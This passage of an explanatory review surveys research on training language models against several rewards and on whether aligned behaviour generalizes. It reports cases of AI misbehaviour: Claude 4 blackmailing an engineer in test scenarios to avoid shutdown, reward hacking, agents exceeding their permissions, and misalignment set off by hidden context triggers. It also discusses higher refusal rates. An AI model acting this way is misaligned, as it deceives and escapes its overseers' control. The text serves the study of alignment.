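Lu and Jiang say the mismatch arises because the law covers only a single step. That can't be the whole explanation, since a reward that rises at every step can't fall over many, so real training must differ from the ideal step. One likely difference is that the law treats each prompt separately, while a real update changes parameters that all prompts share. A model that learns to be brief on easy problems may then also leave out reasoning it needs on hard ones.

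To explain why models differ, Lu and Jiang turn to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. If $V$ is the average combined score and $V^*$ its highest possible value, the condition is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla V\|^2 \ge \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

for some positive $\mu$. It means that the gradient can't vanish while the score is still far from its best, so training doesn't stall. They prove that $\mu$ is larger when the model already gives the best answer with high probability. This might explain why Qwen3 did better, but Lu and Jiang say that some of the quantities involved are too expensive to compute for modern language models. Even a large $\mu$ protects only the total, and an individual reward can still fall.

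### Raising the weight of a reward that is losing out

Lu and Jiang use the covariance law to design a training method called COVER. After each batch of answers, it does the following:

1. For each reward, compute the covariance between that reward and how strongly the update favours each answer.
2. Add the result to a moving average, $\bar c_m$, to smooth out noise.
3. If the average is below a target $c_m^*$, raise the reward's weight $\lambda_m = e^{u_m}$ through the update $u_m \leftarrow u_m + \eta_\lambda\,(c_m^* - \bar c_m)$, where $\eta_\lambda$ sets the speed. Otherwise, leave the weight alone.

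A positive target lets COVER act before a reward starts to fall. The table shows how the target for accuracy affected Qwen2.5-1.5B on the maths problems:

| Target | Accuracy's final share of the weights | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Final conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 35.8% | 14.9 points | 95.9% |
| 0.15 | 38% | 35.1% | 16.5 points | 97.9% |
| 0.20 | 46% | 38.9% | 12.8 points | 94.6% |
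| 0.40 | 74% | 43.5% | 10.1 points | 85.9% |

The covariance for accuracy normally stayed between 0.05 and 0.16, and targets within that range made no clear difference. Targets of 0.20 and above were never reached, so the weight on accuracy rose at every step. At its most effective settings, COVER therefore acted more like a fixed schedule for raising the weight than a method for adjusting it to meet a target, and a simple schedule might have worked as well. Even the best setting left accuracy 10 points lower than training on accuracy alone.

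In a single run on Qwen3-1.7B, COVER also cut the fall in accuracy from 20 points to 4. On a programming task, it cut the fall in the share of working programs from 14 points to 9. But on Qwen2.5-7B, only the lowest target, 0.10, reliably helped. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER makes responses less concise when it protects a declining reward, and that it can't reverse a sudden collapse.

### Can a better update satisfy both preferences?

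Other researchers have tried to improve the direction of each update. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, which gives each preference its own DPO loss and combines the gradients with a modified version of CAGrad, one of the conflict-reducing methods from multi-task learning. The modification, called clipping, stops CAGrad's correction from giving any preference more weight than the user chose.

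One of their tests used about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human judges had chosen the better summary in each pair, and the second preference was simply for the shorter one. In 60% of pairs, the two preferences chose opposite winners. Chen and colleagues measured success on each preference with a margin between 0 and 1, obtained by applying the sigmoid function to the difference between the winner's and loser's log-probabilities. When the preferences disagree, the winner for one is the loser for the other, so the two margins always add up to 1. If 60% of the test pairs also conflict, the average margins can add up to at most

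$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$$

or 0.7 each if they are equal. Better training can't remove this limit.

RACO improved both margins in cases where a plain weighted loss generally improved the preference with more weight and harmed the other. Since the conflicting pairs contribute a fixed amount to the sum of the two margins, the joint improvement must have come from pairs in which the shorter summary was also the better one. So RACO learned more from the pairs where the preferences agree, and the trade-off in the other pairs remained.

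RACO's advantage was less consistent in tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. When the two goals were weighted equally, GPT-5.1 rated RACO's answers above those of two competing methods in 47% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the model and the competitor. Chen and colleagues also set the strength of the correction separately for different kinds of model, so part of the gain may come from tuning, as Xin and colleagues found for earlier methods.

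In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from MGDA, which looks for a step that improves every objective. They show that small MGDA steps improve every objective with nonzero weight by the same amount, so a reward that has almost reached its maximum holds back the others. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length or its squared length before applying MGDA, so that rewards with longer gradients, which often have more left to gain, improve faster.

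They trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, on one preference or both. These are the results on HH-RLHF, with higher scores better:

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.75 | 5.25 | 75% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.44 | −5.02 | 51% |
| Harmlessness only | −2.53 | 13.07 | 99.8% |
| Both, with MGDA | 10.90 | 8.22 | 84% |
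| Both, with GAPO (squared length) | 12.87 | 9.58 | 89% |

Joint training produced a more helpful model than training on helpfulness alone, although the two preferences supposedly conflict. This held even for ordinary MGDA. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, the other dataset that Li and colleagues used, the helpfulness specialist scored 9.52 and the same version of GAPO scored only 7.67. Whether a second preference helps or hurts the first therefore depends on the data, even with the same model and training method.

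### Safety first, helpfulness second

Developers often train on preferences one after another, so later training could undo earlier training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested whether this happens in agents, which are language models that act through tools such as databases and email. The test has 144 tasks with simulated tools. Another model scores each attempt from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness.

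Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to give a patient "a larger dosage" of a diabetes drug without saying how much. Qwen2.5-7B made up a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the amount.

Plaut used DPO to train four open models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some copies trained on safety or helpfulness alone, some on one and then the other, and some on both at once. Plaut defines the persistence of safety as

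$$\frac{\text{safety after both stages} - \text{safety after helpfulness only}}{\text{safety after safety only} - \text{safety after helpfulness only}}$$

where "both stages" means safety training followed by helpfulness training. If helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1.5 and safety training alone gave 2.5, a model with a score of 2.34 after both stages would have a persistence of 84%. That was the average across the four models. In the reverse order, helpfulness hardly persisted at all, with averages of 4% and 11% under two training settings.

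This doesn't necessarily mean that safety training formed a more robust representation. Before training, the models already scored between 2.2 and 2.7 for helpfulness but only 1.4 to 1.7 for safety, so helpfulness training had much less room to change them. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective but hasn't ruled it out, and didn't examine the models' internal activity. The test is also mild, because helpfulness training doesn't reward harm directly. Earlier studies that Plaut cites removed chat models' refusals by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples.

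Plaut's other main finding is that, across all the training runs, the more a model gained in safety, the more it lost in helpfulness. A linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Training on both at once didn't avoid this trade-off, as the result fell on the same line.

Yet safety and helpfulness are compatible on most of these tasks. An agent that looks up the missing information before acting can earn full marks for both, and GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety. The two scores were almost uncorrelated in the attempts Plaut used as training data. The trained models may have learned how readily to act in general, but not how to recognize when a task needs more information. That would resemble the specialist reward models, which learned to favour refusals or answers whatever the request. However, Plaut had fewer usable pairs for joint training, so a larger dataset might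 have led to a better strategy.

### Do several imperfect rewards resist exploitation better than one?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. One common defence is an ensemble, a group of reward models that all estimate the same preference. In principle, an answer that exploits a flaw in one of them will get a low score from the others.

Suppose each reward model has a 10% chance of having a certain flaw. Every model scores an honest answer 1, while a bad answer scores 2.5 from a model with the flaw and 0 from a model without it. A single model then scores the bad answer higher 10% of the time. With three independent models, the bad answer gets a higher average score only if at least two have the flaw, which has a probability of 2.8%. If each answer is instead given the lowest of its three scores, the bad answer scores higher only if all three models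 have the flaw, which has a probability of 0.1%.

This protection can fail if the models share training data and a starting network, because they may all have the same flaw. If they do, the risk goes back up to 10%, however many models there are. Training also searches through a vast number of answers, which gives it many chances to find an exploit. With a thousand different exploits, each with an independent 0.1% chance of fooling all three models, the chance that at least one works is 63%. Using the lowest score also penalizes some good answers. If each model wrongly marks down 10% of good answers, independently of the others, 27% will get a low score from at least one model.

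Combining rewards for different qualities can also prevent failures caused by training on one alone, though in Lu and Jiang's experiments it sometimes made results worse. On the maths problems, training for conciseness alone produced two-token responses that were never correct, and training for clarity alone produced long ones that were correct 13% of the time. Adding the other rewards prevented both outcomes. But the accuracy reward, which directly checks the answer, worked best alone. Extra rewards helped most when they added a good measure to poor ones, and did harm in the reverse case.

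A single loophole can also satisfy several rewards. When Lu and Jiang trained a model to summarize news articles, they rewarded it for covering the content of a reference summary, for not using words absent from that summary, and for being brief. A summary of a few well-chosen words satisfies the last two rewards. The model's summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and the coverage score fell from 0.24 to 0.05. COVER raised the weight on coverage at every step but did not prevent the collapse.

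Another approach treats one preference as a limit and maximizes the other within it. Safe RLHF, which Li and colleagues use as a comparison, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. It then maximizes the average reward, minus the usual KL penalty, on the condition that no answer has a cost above zero. Once an answer is within the limit, lowering its cost further brings no benefit, so training puts less pressure on the policy to exploit errors in the cost model. In practice, the limit is enforced through a penalty whose weight adjusts during training, and the policy can still exceed the limit.

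Safe RLHF barely changed the share of harmless answers in Li and colleagues' tests. The share rose from 75% to 76% on HH-RLHF and fell from 69% to 68% on PKU-SafeRLHF. A constrained method also fell short in Lu and Jiang's instruction-following experiment. The model trained with it followed more instructions than those trained with the other methods they compared, but its conciseness score was 0.58, below the required minimum of 0.85.

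## Does training on many good traits make aligned behaviour generalize?

Most of these preference experiments tested models on tasks much like their training tasks. Bad behaviour does carry over to new situations, which is one reason to think good behaviour might too.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when narrow training on bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour on unrelated topics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented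 the same code as material for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests that the model had learned from what the code implied about its author's intentions. In Nadaf's own tests on a smaller model, however, the course version produced at least as many misaligned answers as the original.

Other researchers have found limits to the effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the GPT-4o result, tested 12 open models, and found that the misalignment appears after a model has almost finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training early often avoids it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the misalignment spreads less to prompts whose internal representations, before fine-tuning, are far from those of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates of misalignment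 shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

Researchers still disagree about why the behaviour spreads. On one popular account, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and fine-tuning changes which character it plays. Nadaf looked for such a character in a 14-billion-parameter model. The model read the same text twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once with an instruction that the speaker was cautious. The differences in the model's activity lay along similar directions in four unrelated fields. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes that behaviour spread.

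If the account is right, training on good behaviour in a few settings should spread too.

### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, planning for what could go wrong, and corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown). They also chose twelve domains, from health and law to mathematics and creative writing. A language model then wrote realistic conversations, each designed to test one trait in one domain. The researchers steered it towards cases with competing values, conflicting interests, hostile framing or uncertain facts, so that neither plain helpfulness nor refusal would be enough.

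In one engineering conversation, important visitors will tour a site in 50 minutes, and the director wants brighter status lights on its robots. Changing the brightness requires a firmware update, and most of the 620 robots are busy. A good response is to look for a workaround, or to update only a few robots that are on their chargers, with a plan for stopping and reversing the update, and to state plainly what risk remains.

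Here the director's wish competes with safety, but the scoring criteria already specify how to balance the two, and the model is trained on a single score for each conversation. This conflict between values within a situation therefore need not produce gradient conflict between objectives.

The researchers made these conversations 5% of the data for reinforcement learning and kept the usual data for the other 95%. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on the usual data. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. More importantly, it did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other people had built independently or for other purposes, on subjects such as deception, reward hacking and health advice. The mean gain was 9.1 percentage points.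 Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores fell significantly on three evaluations.

The model might have learned to recognize tests and behave well only in them. Jagadeesh and colleagues address this with the 16 evaluations that use data from real users. The model improved on 14 of them, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. That implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 evaluations, so the model also improved in realistic conversations, but only about a third as much. Some of this gap may be because the evaluations left different amounts of room for improvement.

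Refusals are another possible explanation. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. On prompts that both models answered, the trait-trained model still scored an average of 0.110 higher on a 0-to-1 scale across 20 evaluations. But seven of these evaluations measure the traits used in training. The average gain on the other 13, calculated from the reported scores, was 0.061, and the gains on scheming and on two deception tests were 0.011 or less. The model's judgement improved in some areas, but refusals may account for most of the benefit on those three tests. Refusing may well be the right response to many of these prompts.

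The trait-trained model made these gains without losing ability. It scored 76.2% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 71.5% for the baseline, and also did better at software engineering.

### Which part of the training mattered?

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained three more models, each time changing what went into the extra 5%:

| Conversations in the extra 5% | What the reward favoured | Result compared with the baseline |
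|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | Good traits | Better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations |
| Health only | Good traits | Better on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations |
| All except health and science | Good traits | Gains on health evaluations similar to those from all domains |
| All twelve domains | Generic helpfulness and following instructions | No significant gain on any of 10 evaluations |

The health-only result is the best evidence that good behaviour spreads, and it shows that a broad set of domains was not necessary. The mean gain was 11.3 points, and 14 of the 17 improvements were statistically significant. The score for avoiding cheating on programming tasks that no honest solution can pass rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although none of the extra data concerned programming.

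The helpfulness control shows that exposure to dilemmas was not enough. The control was trained on the same difficult conversations as the main model, but its reward did not favour the traits. The main model, trained with the trait reward, improved significantly on seven of the same ten evaluations.

The controls don't fully settle whether breadth and value conflict help. None of them compared training on one trait with training on fifteen, so they don't show whether many traits generalize better than one. No control removed the value conflict from the scenarios either. That would require conversations in which, for example, the honest answer is also the one the user hopes to hear, scored by the same criteria. If a model trained on these generalized equally well, the conflict would be unnecessary.

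There is some reason to expect that training on many good traits wouldn't make aligned behaviour generalize. When honesty and pleasing the user always lead to the same answer, a model can score perfectly in training just by pleasing the user. A dilemma separates the two by making them require different answers, just as random pairing would separate Shah and colleagues' digits from their vehicles. But dilemmas would then help because they are more informative data, and any other examples in which pleasing the user leads to the wrong answer might have the same effect.

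It is also uncertain how far the traits share a common cause. Before the training experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. If a single character produced all good behaviour, a model that did well on one evaluation should usually do well on the others. The average rank correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, though chance alone would rarely produce more than 0.029. Removing the part of the scores that general capability predicts lowered the average to 0.063. So the evaluations share some structure, but most of what each one measures is specific to it. And because the study measured behaviour, not internal activity, it can't show that the training produced more general features.

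### Does the behaviour survive pressure?

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested persistence by telling the models to play a harmful character. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser cut the baseline's average score across five health and mental-health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained model's score fell less than half as far, from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to act as a careful medical adviser raised both models' scores by about 0.09. The trait-trained model was therefore more difficult to steer towards harm, without being harder to steer in general.

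They also fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, and measured how far their scores fell:

| Evaluation | Fall for the model before reinforcement learning | Fall for the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
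| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |

The trait-trained model still learned to give bad medical advice, but much less of the damage spread to other topics. The good traits may not explain this difference, because the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, whereas the baseline in the earlier comparisons had received the same amount as the trait-trained model. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, extensive reinforcement learning might protect a model against later fine-tuning regardless of what it rewards. The test with harmful characters used the matched baseline and is better evidence, though it covered only health topics.

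### Variety with the amount of data held fixed

A smaller experiment separates variety from quantity more cleanly. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful. They fine-tuned copies of it on 500 helpful answers and 500 safe answers to harmful requests. For some copies the harmful requests covered many categories, while for others they all concerned harassment or all concerned illegal acts. The researchers repeated this with four sets of written principles, based on consequences, duties, virtues or obedience to humans. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers, averaged over the four sets:

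| Safety examples | All requests | Chemical and biological | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 98% | 91% |
| 500 on harassment | 25% | 39% | 27% |
| 500 on illegal acts | 13% | 9% | 20% |
| 500 on many categories | 9% | 10% | 9% |

Training on harassment examples alone achieved about 80% of the overall reduction in harmful answers achieved by training on mixed examples, and training on examples of illegal acts alone achieved about 95%. Del Pinal and colleagues had removed anything about weapons from the harassment examples and anything about misinformation from the examples of illegal acts. In each case, harmful answers about the excluded topic still fell by more than half, though less than with mixed training.

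Variety helped when the number of examples stayed the same, but a single category accounted for most of the improvement. The benefit of variety is hard to interpret, because the mixed examples came from the same categories as the test. The test also counts only harmful answers, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

The models learned more than just to refuse. After training on harassment examples written from a consequentialist viewpoint, the model gave the utilitarian response to 84% of statements designed to detect that outlook, up from 61%. Its agreement with the duty-based outlook fell from 63% to 32%. None of the training examples resembled the test statements.

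Nadaf found that variety also makes bad behaviour generalize more. Dividing a fixed amount of bad data among four domains produced more broad misalignment than keeping it in one. Neither merging the effects of separate training runs nor the variety of the text itself fully explained the increase. This is a clear case of variety increasing generalization without extra data, although the result comes from only one model. The effect didn't require conflicting objectives, since bad advice about medicine, money, sport and code all points towards the same reckless character.

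Good behaviour may spread across tasks more easily than bad behaviour. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment was usually strongest on the kind of task used to induce it, but fine-tuning on good answers mostly brought misalignment close to zero whichever task the answers came from. The models were aligned before misalignment was induced, so this second round of training may have restored old behaviour more than it taught new behaviour.

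### Examples of good behaviour or reasons for it?

The answers a model sees also affect what it learns from a dilemma. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dealt with a failure in Claude 4. In fictional tests, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. These tests, called honeypots, give the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers averaged results over three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

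They first tried the obvious remedy, which was to generate thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 on answers that resisted the temptation to misbehave. They then generated a second set of answers by adding an instruction to think carefully about ethics and rules, and removed the instruction before training. In these answers, the assistant usually took the same action but explained why it was right. Finally, they tried a quite different dataset, "difficult advice", in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant advises them.

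| Training data | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, good actions | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots, good actions with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The honeypot datasets all contained the same kind of conflict between a goal and a rule, but models improved far more when the answers explained the choice. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, since using 8,000 transcripts from each dataset gave similar results. These explanations were written for the user, as the models' hidden reasoning was switched off.

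The advice dataset matched the largest honeypot dataset with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the assistant in it never faces a dilemma of its own or uses any tools. The model trained on advice also generalized better, doing best overall on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots had lowered honeypot scores but had not reduced misbehaviour on that kind of assessment.

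Again, exposure to dilemmas helped little unless the answers were carefully revised. For the advice dataset, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles. Skipping this rewrite raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. Skipping a similar step that improved the users' questions raised it only to 2%. This fits OpenAI's control with the helpfulness reward, where training on hard cases brought no significant improvement without the right signal about how to handle them.

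It is less clear that the reasons themselves cause the generalisation. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the idea with a trivial habit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths solutions with the final answer in a box, and it then boxed 10.3% of its answers to questions unrelated to maths. When every training solution also included a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But a neutral sentence, stating only that the question came from a larger set of problems, raised it to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other filler sentences had smaller effects, and only the stated rule led the model to box nearly all its answers.

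Boxing answers has little to do with ethics, but de la Fuente and Conmy ran a closer test by training models on advice that involved animals. Models trained on answers that gave the animals' suffering as a reason showed more concern for animals on new questions than models trained on answers that made the same recommendations for ordinary practical reasons. The improvement may not last, though. They also found that later fine-tuning on harmless data could erase good behaviour that a larger model had learned from written examples, while leaving the model's abilities intact.

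### One rule or a habit for each context?

A model can behave well in every test and still not have learned a general rule. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to hack their rewards and had become misaligned in other ways. They then gave the models ordinary preference training for safety on prompts that resembled chat. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment disappeared from the chat evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on some evaluations in which the model acted as an agent.

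The two-case example helps to explain how this can happen. Let the model's output be $a + bc$, where +1 means good behaviour and −1 means bad. The signal $c$ is now $+s$ in chat and $-s$ in agentic tasks, so $s$ measures how strongly the network distinguishes the two contexts. Suppose that the model starts out bad in both, with $a = -1$ and $b = 0$, and then trains on chat alone. Each step changes $a$ and $b$ in the ratio 1 to $s$. By the time $a$ has risen by $k$, the output in chat has risen by $k(1+s^2)$ and the output in agentic tasks by $k(1-s^2)$. The share of the improvement that carries over is therefore

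$$\frac{1-s^2}{1+s^2}$$

| Strength of the context signal, $s$ | Improvement that reaches agentic tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.73 | 30% |
| 1 | 0% |

With a signal of 0.73, chat behaviour becomes perfect while 70% of the misalignment in agentic tasks remains. Real networks are far more complicated, but the calculation is consistent with the finding that fine-tuning has less effect on prompts whose representations are far from those of the training data.

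Conflicting objectives can push a network to encode the cue that distinguishes two cases, which is one of the better arguments for them. But a network that encodes the cue strongly can also more easily learn a separate habit for each case. Richer features may therefore make aligned behaviour generalize less, unless training also covers both contexts. In the example, requiring good behaviour in both contexts gives $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, a single rule that ignores the context.

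Dubiński and colleagues produced such separate habits on purpose. They fine-tuned models on bad data that they had diluted or excused in some way, and then asked the same kinds of question with and without a reminder of that data:

| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |
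| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | Almost 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | Almost 0% | 7.1% |

One model was trained on code and chat mixed together, and another on code first and then chat. For both, the reminder was an instruction to put the answer inside a Python code template. The misbehaviour it set off went beyond code to include harmful advice and extreme opinions. The mixed data was varied and called for opposite kinds of behaviour in code and chat, but the model satisfied both by using the context to tell them apart. Training on good chats afterwards worked much better than mixing them in, leaving a small misalignment rate of 0.4%.

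MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success when they told the model, only during training, that reward hacking was acceptable. This instruction reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. But in smaller experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, this kind of instruction could become a trigger for the bad behaviour.

Varying the context of good examples is a more direct way to discourage separate habits. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues now think this was largely responsible for the blackmail. They added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to existing prompts with harmful requests. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were never needed. The model then improved slightly but significantly faster on the honeypots. The additions made the data more varied without introducing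 a new objective or conflict. They may have helped because the mere presence of tools no longer marked a situation as different from safety training.

Even between two agentic tasks, good behaviour carries over only partly. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), agents could gain by exceeding their permissions. After safety training on one kind of task, an agent never exceeded its permissions in 48 attempts at that task. On a different kind of task that it had not been trained on, it did so in 27.4% of 62 attempts, compared with 45.2% for an agent trained on the first task without the safety objective.

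## Should the values a model is trained on agree with one another?

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model on fifteen good traits but didn't compare traits that support one another with traits that conflict. Developers choose between the two, knowingly or not, whenever they specify how a model should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec both contain many values, and training on one value can weaken another. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects and then tested whether models retain a set of values more firmly when the values are similar.

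### Side effects of training on one value

Liu and colleagues took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and not moralizing unasked. For 49 of them, public preference data contained enough examples to train on. They trained a separate copy of each of four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on each of these values. They did this once with DPO, using 4,000 pairs of answers per value, and once by having the models imitate 5,000 written examples.

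They then scored every copy on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a model's score for a value is $a$ before training and $a'$ afterwards, the shift is

$$G = \frac{a'-a}{1-a} \;\text{ if the score rises,} \qquad G = \frac{a'-a}{a} \;\text{ if it falls}$$

A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the gap to 1, so $G = 0.25$. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 is a loss of a quarter of the original value, so $G = -0.25$.

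Training a model on one value moved it towards that value, by an average of 0.26 to 0.42 depending on the model and method, but also shifted its other values. In Qwen3-8B trained with DPO, the trained value shifted by 0.33 on average and the others by 0.18, up or down, which is more than half as much. In the worst case, training on one value cut the score for another by 79%.

To predict the side effects, Liu and colleagues computed an internal direction for each value, known as a persona vector:

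1. The model answers many prompts under instructions to follow the value, and again under instructions to violate it.
2. The researchers average the model's internal activity at one layer over each group of answers.
3. They subtract the second average from the first.

The subtraction removes most of what the two groups have in common, such as the topics of the prompts, and leaves the difference between following the value and violating it. To choose the layer, they added each candidate vector to the model's activity and kept the layer whose vector pushed the model's answers furthest towards the value.

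The similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Across all pairs of values, the best measures based on internal activity had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the shifts, so training on a value tends to raise other values with similar directions. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.05, so two values can sound alike and still affect each other very little.

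A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking. Similarity can't account for all of the rest, because it is the same in both directions and side effects may not be. For example, training on tact might weaken frankness more than training on frankness weakens tact. But Liu and colleagues calculate that a perfect symmetric measure would reach a correlation of 0.89, so this asymmetry explains little of the shortfall. The side effects were fairly consistent, with an average correlation of 0.76 between different models and training methods.

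### Do coherent sets hold up better?

Liu and colleagues define the coherence of a set of values as the average similarity between its members. Six values form $6 \times 5/2 = 15$ pairs, so for a set with directions $v_1$ to $v_6$,

$$C = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Because coherence is an average, it can be the same for a set of values that all agree slightly and a set split into two conflicting groups. Suppose there are six values, which form fifteen pairs. If every pair has a similarity of 0.2, the coherence is 0.2. If the values instead form two groups of three, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and −0.2 between them, six pairs are within a group and nine are between groups. The coherence is then $(6 \times 0.8 - 9 \times 0.2)/15$, which is also 0.2.

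For the direct test, the researchers drew 64 sets of six values and trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set with DPO, using 2,000 examples per value. They then tried to make each copy abandon its values. They gave it a scenario that tested one value, inserted a reply that violated that value as if the model had written it, and had the user respond "Tell me more". A robust model goes back to following the value. The score was the share of answers that had followed the value without the inserted reply and still did so with it.

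Models trained on more coherent sets of values resisted better, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Coherence computed from written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.12, which could easily be due to chance. Two other ways of scoring robustness gave correlations of 0.58 and 0.62 with the internal measure of coherence, so the finding doesn't depend on the exact scoring method.

This is evidence against the idea that conflicting values make a model more robust, but it is limited because values with low similarity don't necessarily conflict. Two values at right angles, such as using neutral political terms and fixing only the code that the user asked about, may be unrelated. To avoid conflicting signals, Liu and colleagues also used only one pair of answers per prompt and assigned each pair to a single value, so none of the 64 models had to learn opposite preferences for the same prompt.

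Coherent sets may have an advantage that has more to do with the amount of data. If six values are nearly the same, all 12,000 examples teach nearly the same behaviour, whereas in a scattered set each behaviour gets only 2,000. Geometry gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If each direction has length 1, their average has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 5C}{6}}$$

which is 0.41 for six unrelated values and 0.91 for six with a coherence of 0.8. If training on each value pushed the model equally far along its direction, the coherent set would push it more than twice as far along a common line. A scattered set trained on more examples per value might then be just as robust.

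Which values a set contains could matter as well as how coherent the set is. Liu and colleagues grouped a larger collection of values by similarity and found four clusters, which they call attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. A highly coherent set probably comes mostly from one cluster, and some clusters may be easier to defend than others.

The test also covers only one small model and one kind of pressure. It measures how well the trained values persist under a misleading context, not whether they carry over to unfamiliar tasks or survive harmful fine-tuning. With 64 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. It would probably be lower for sets of values chosen at random, because the researchers deliberately included as many very coherent and very scattered sets as middling ones.

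### Conflicts within a published specification

A general assistant needs many different values, so no developer can avoid the problem just by picking six similar ones. The scenarios that Liu and colleagues used for scoring show how often values from a single document can conflict. They excluded pairs of values with very similar descriptions and had an AI model write 20 scenarios for each of the remaining 2,029 pairs. Filtering for quality left an average of five or six usable conflicts per pair.

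In one scenario, a gardener who has read contradictory advice and has no time to check with local experts wants a definite yes or no on whether to prune roses before the first frost, but an honest answer has to admit uncertainty. The 66 values include both avoiding needless hedging and acknowledging the limits of one's knowledge. They also include both asking necessary questions before starting a task and getting on with it without unnecessary questions.

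Words such as "necessary" and "unnecessary" keep these statements from strictly contradicting each other, but the model has to learn how to apply such words from examples or from an explanation of the values. The scenarios were also written to provoke conflict, so their number doesn't indicate how often conflicts arise in ordinary use.

### Explaining values before demonstrating them

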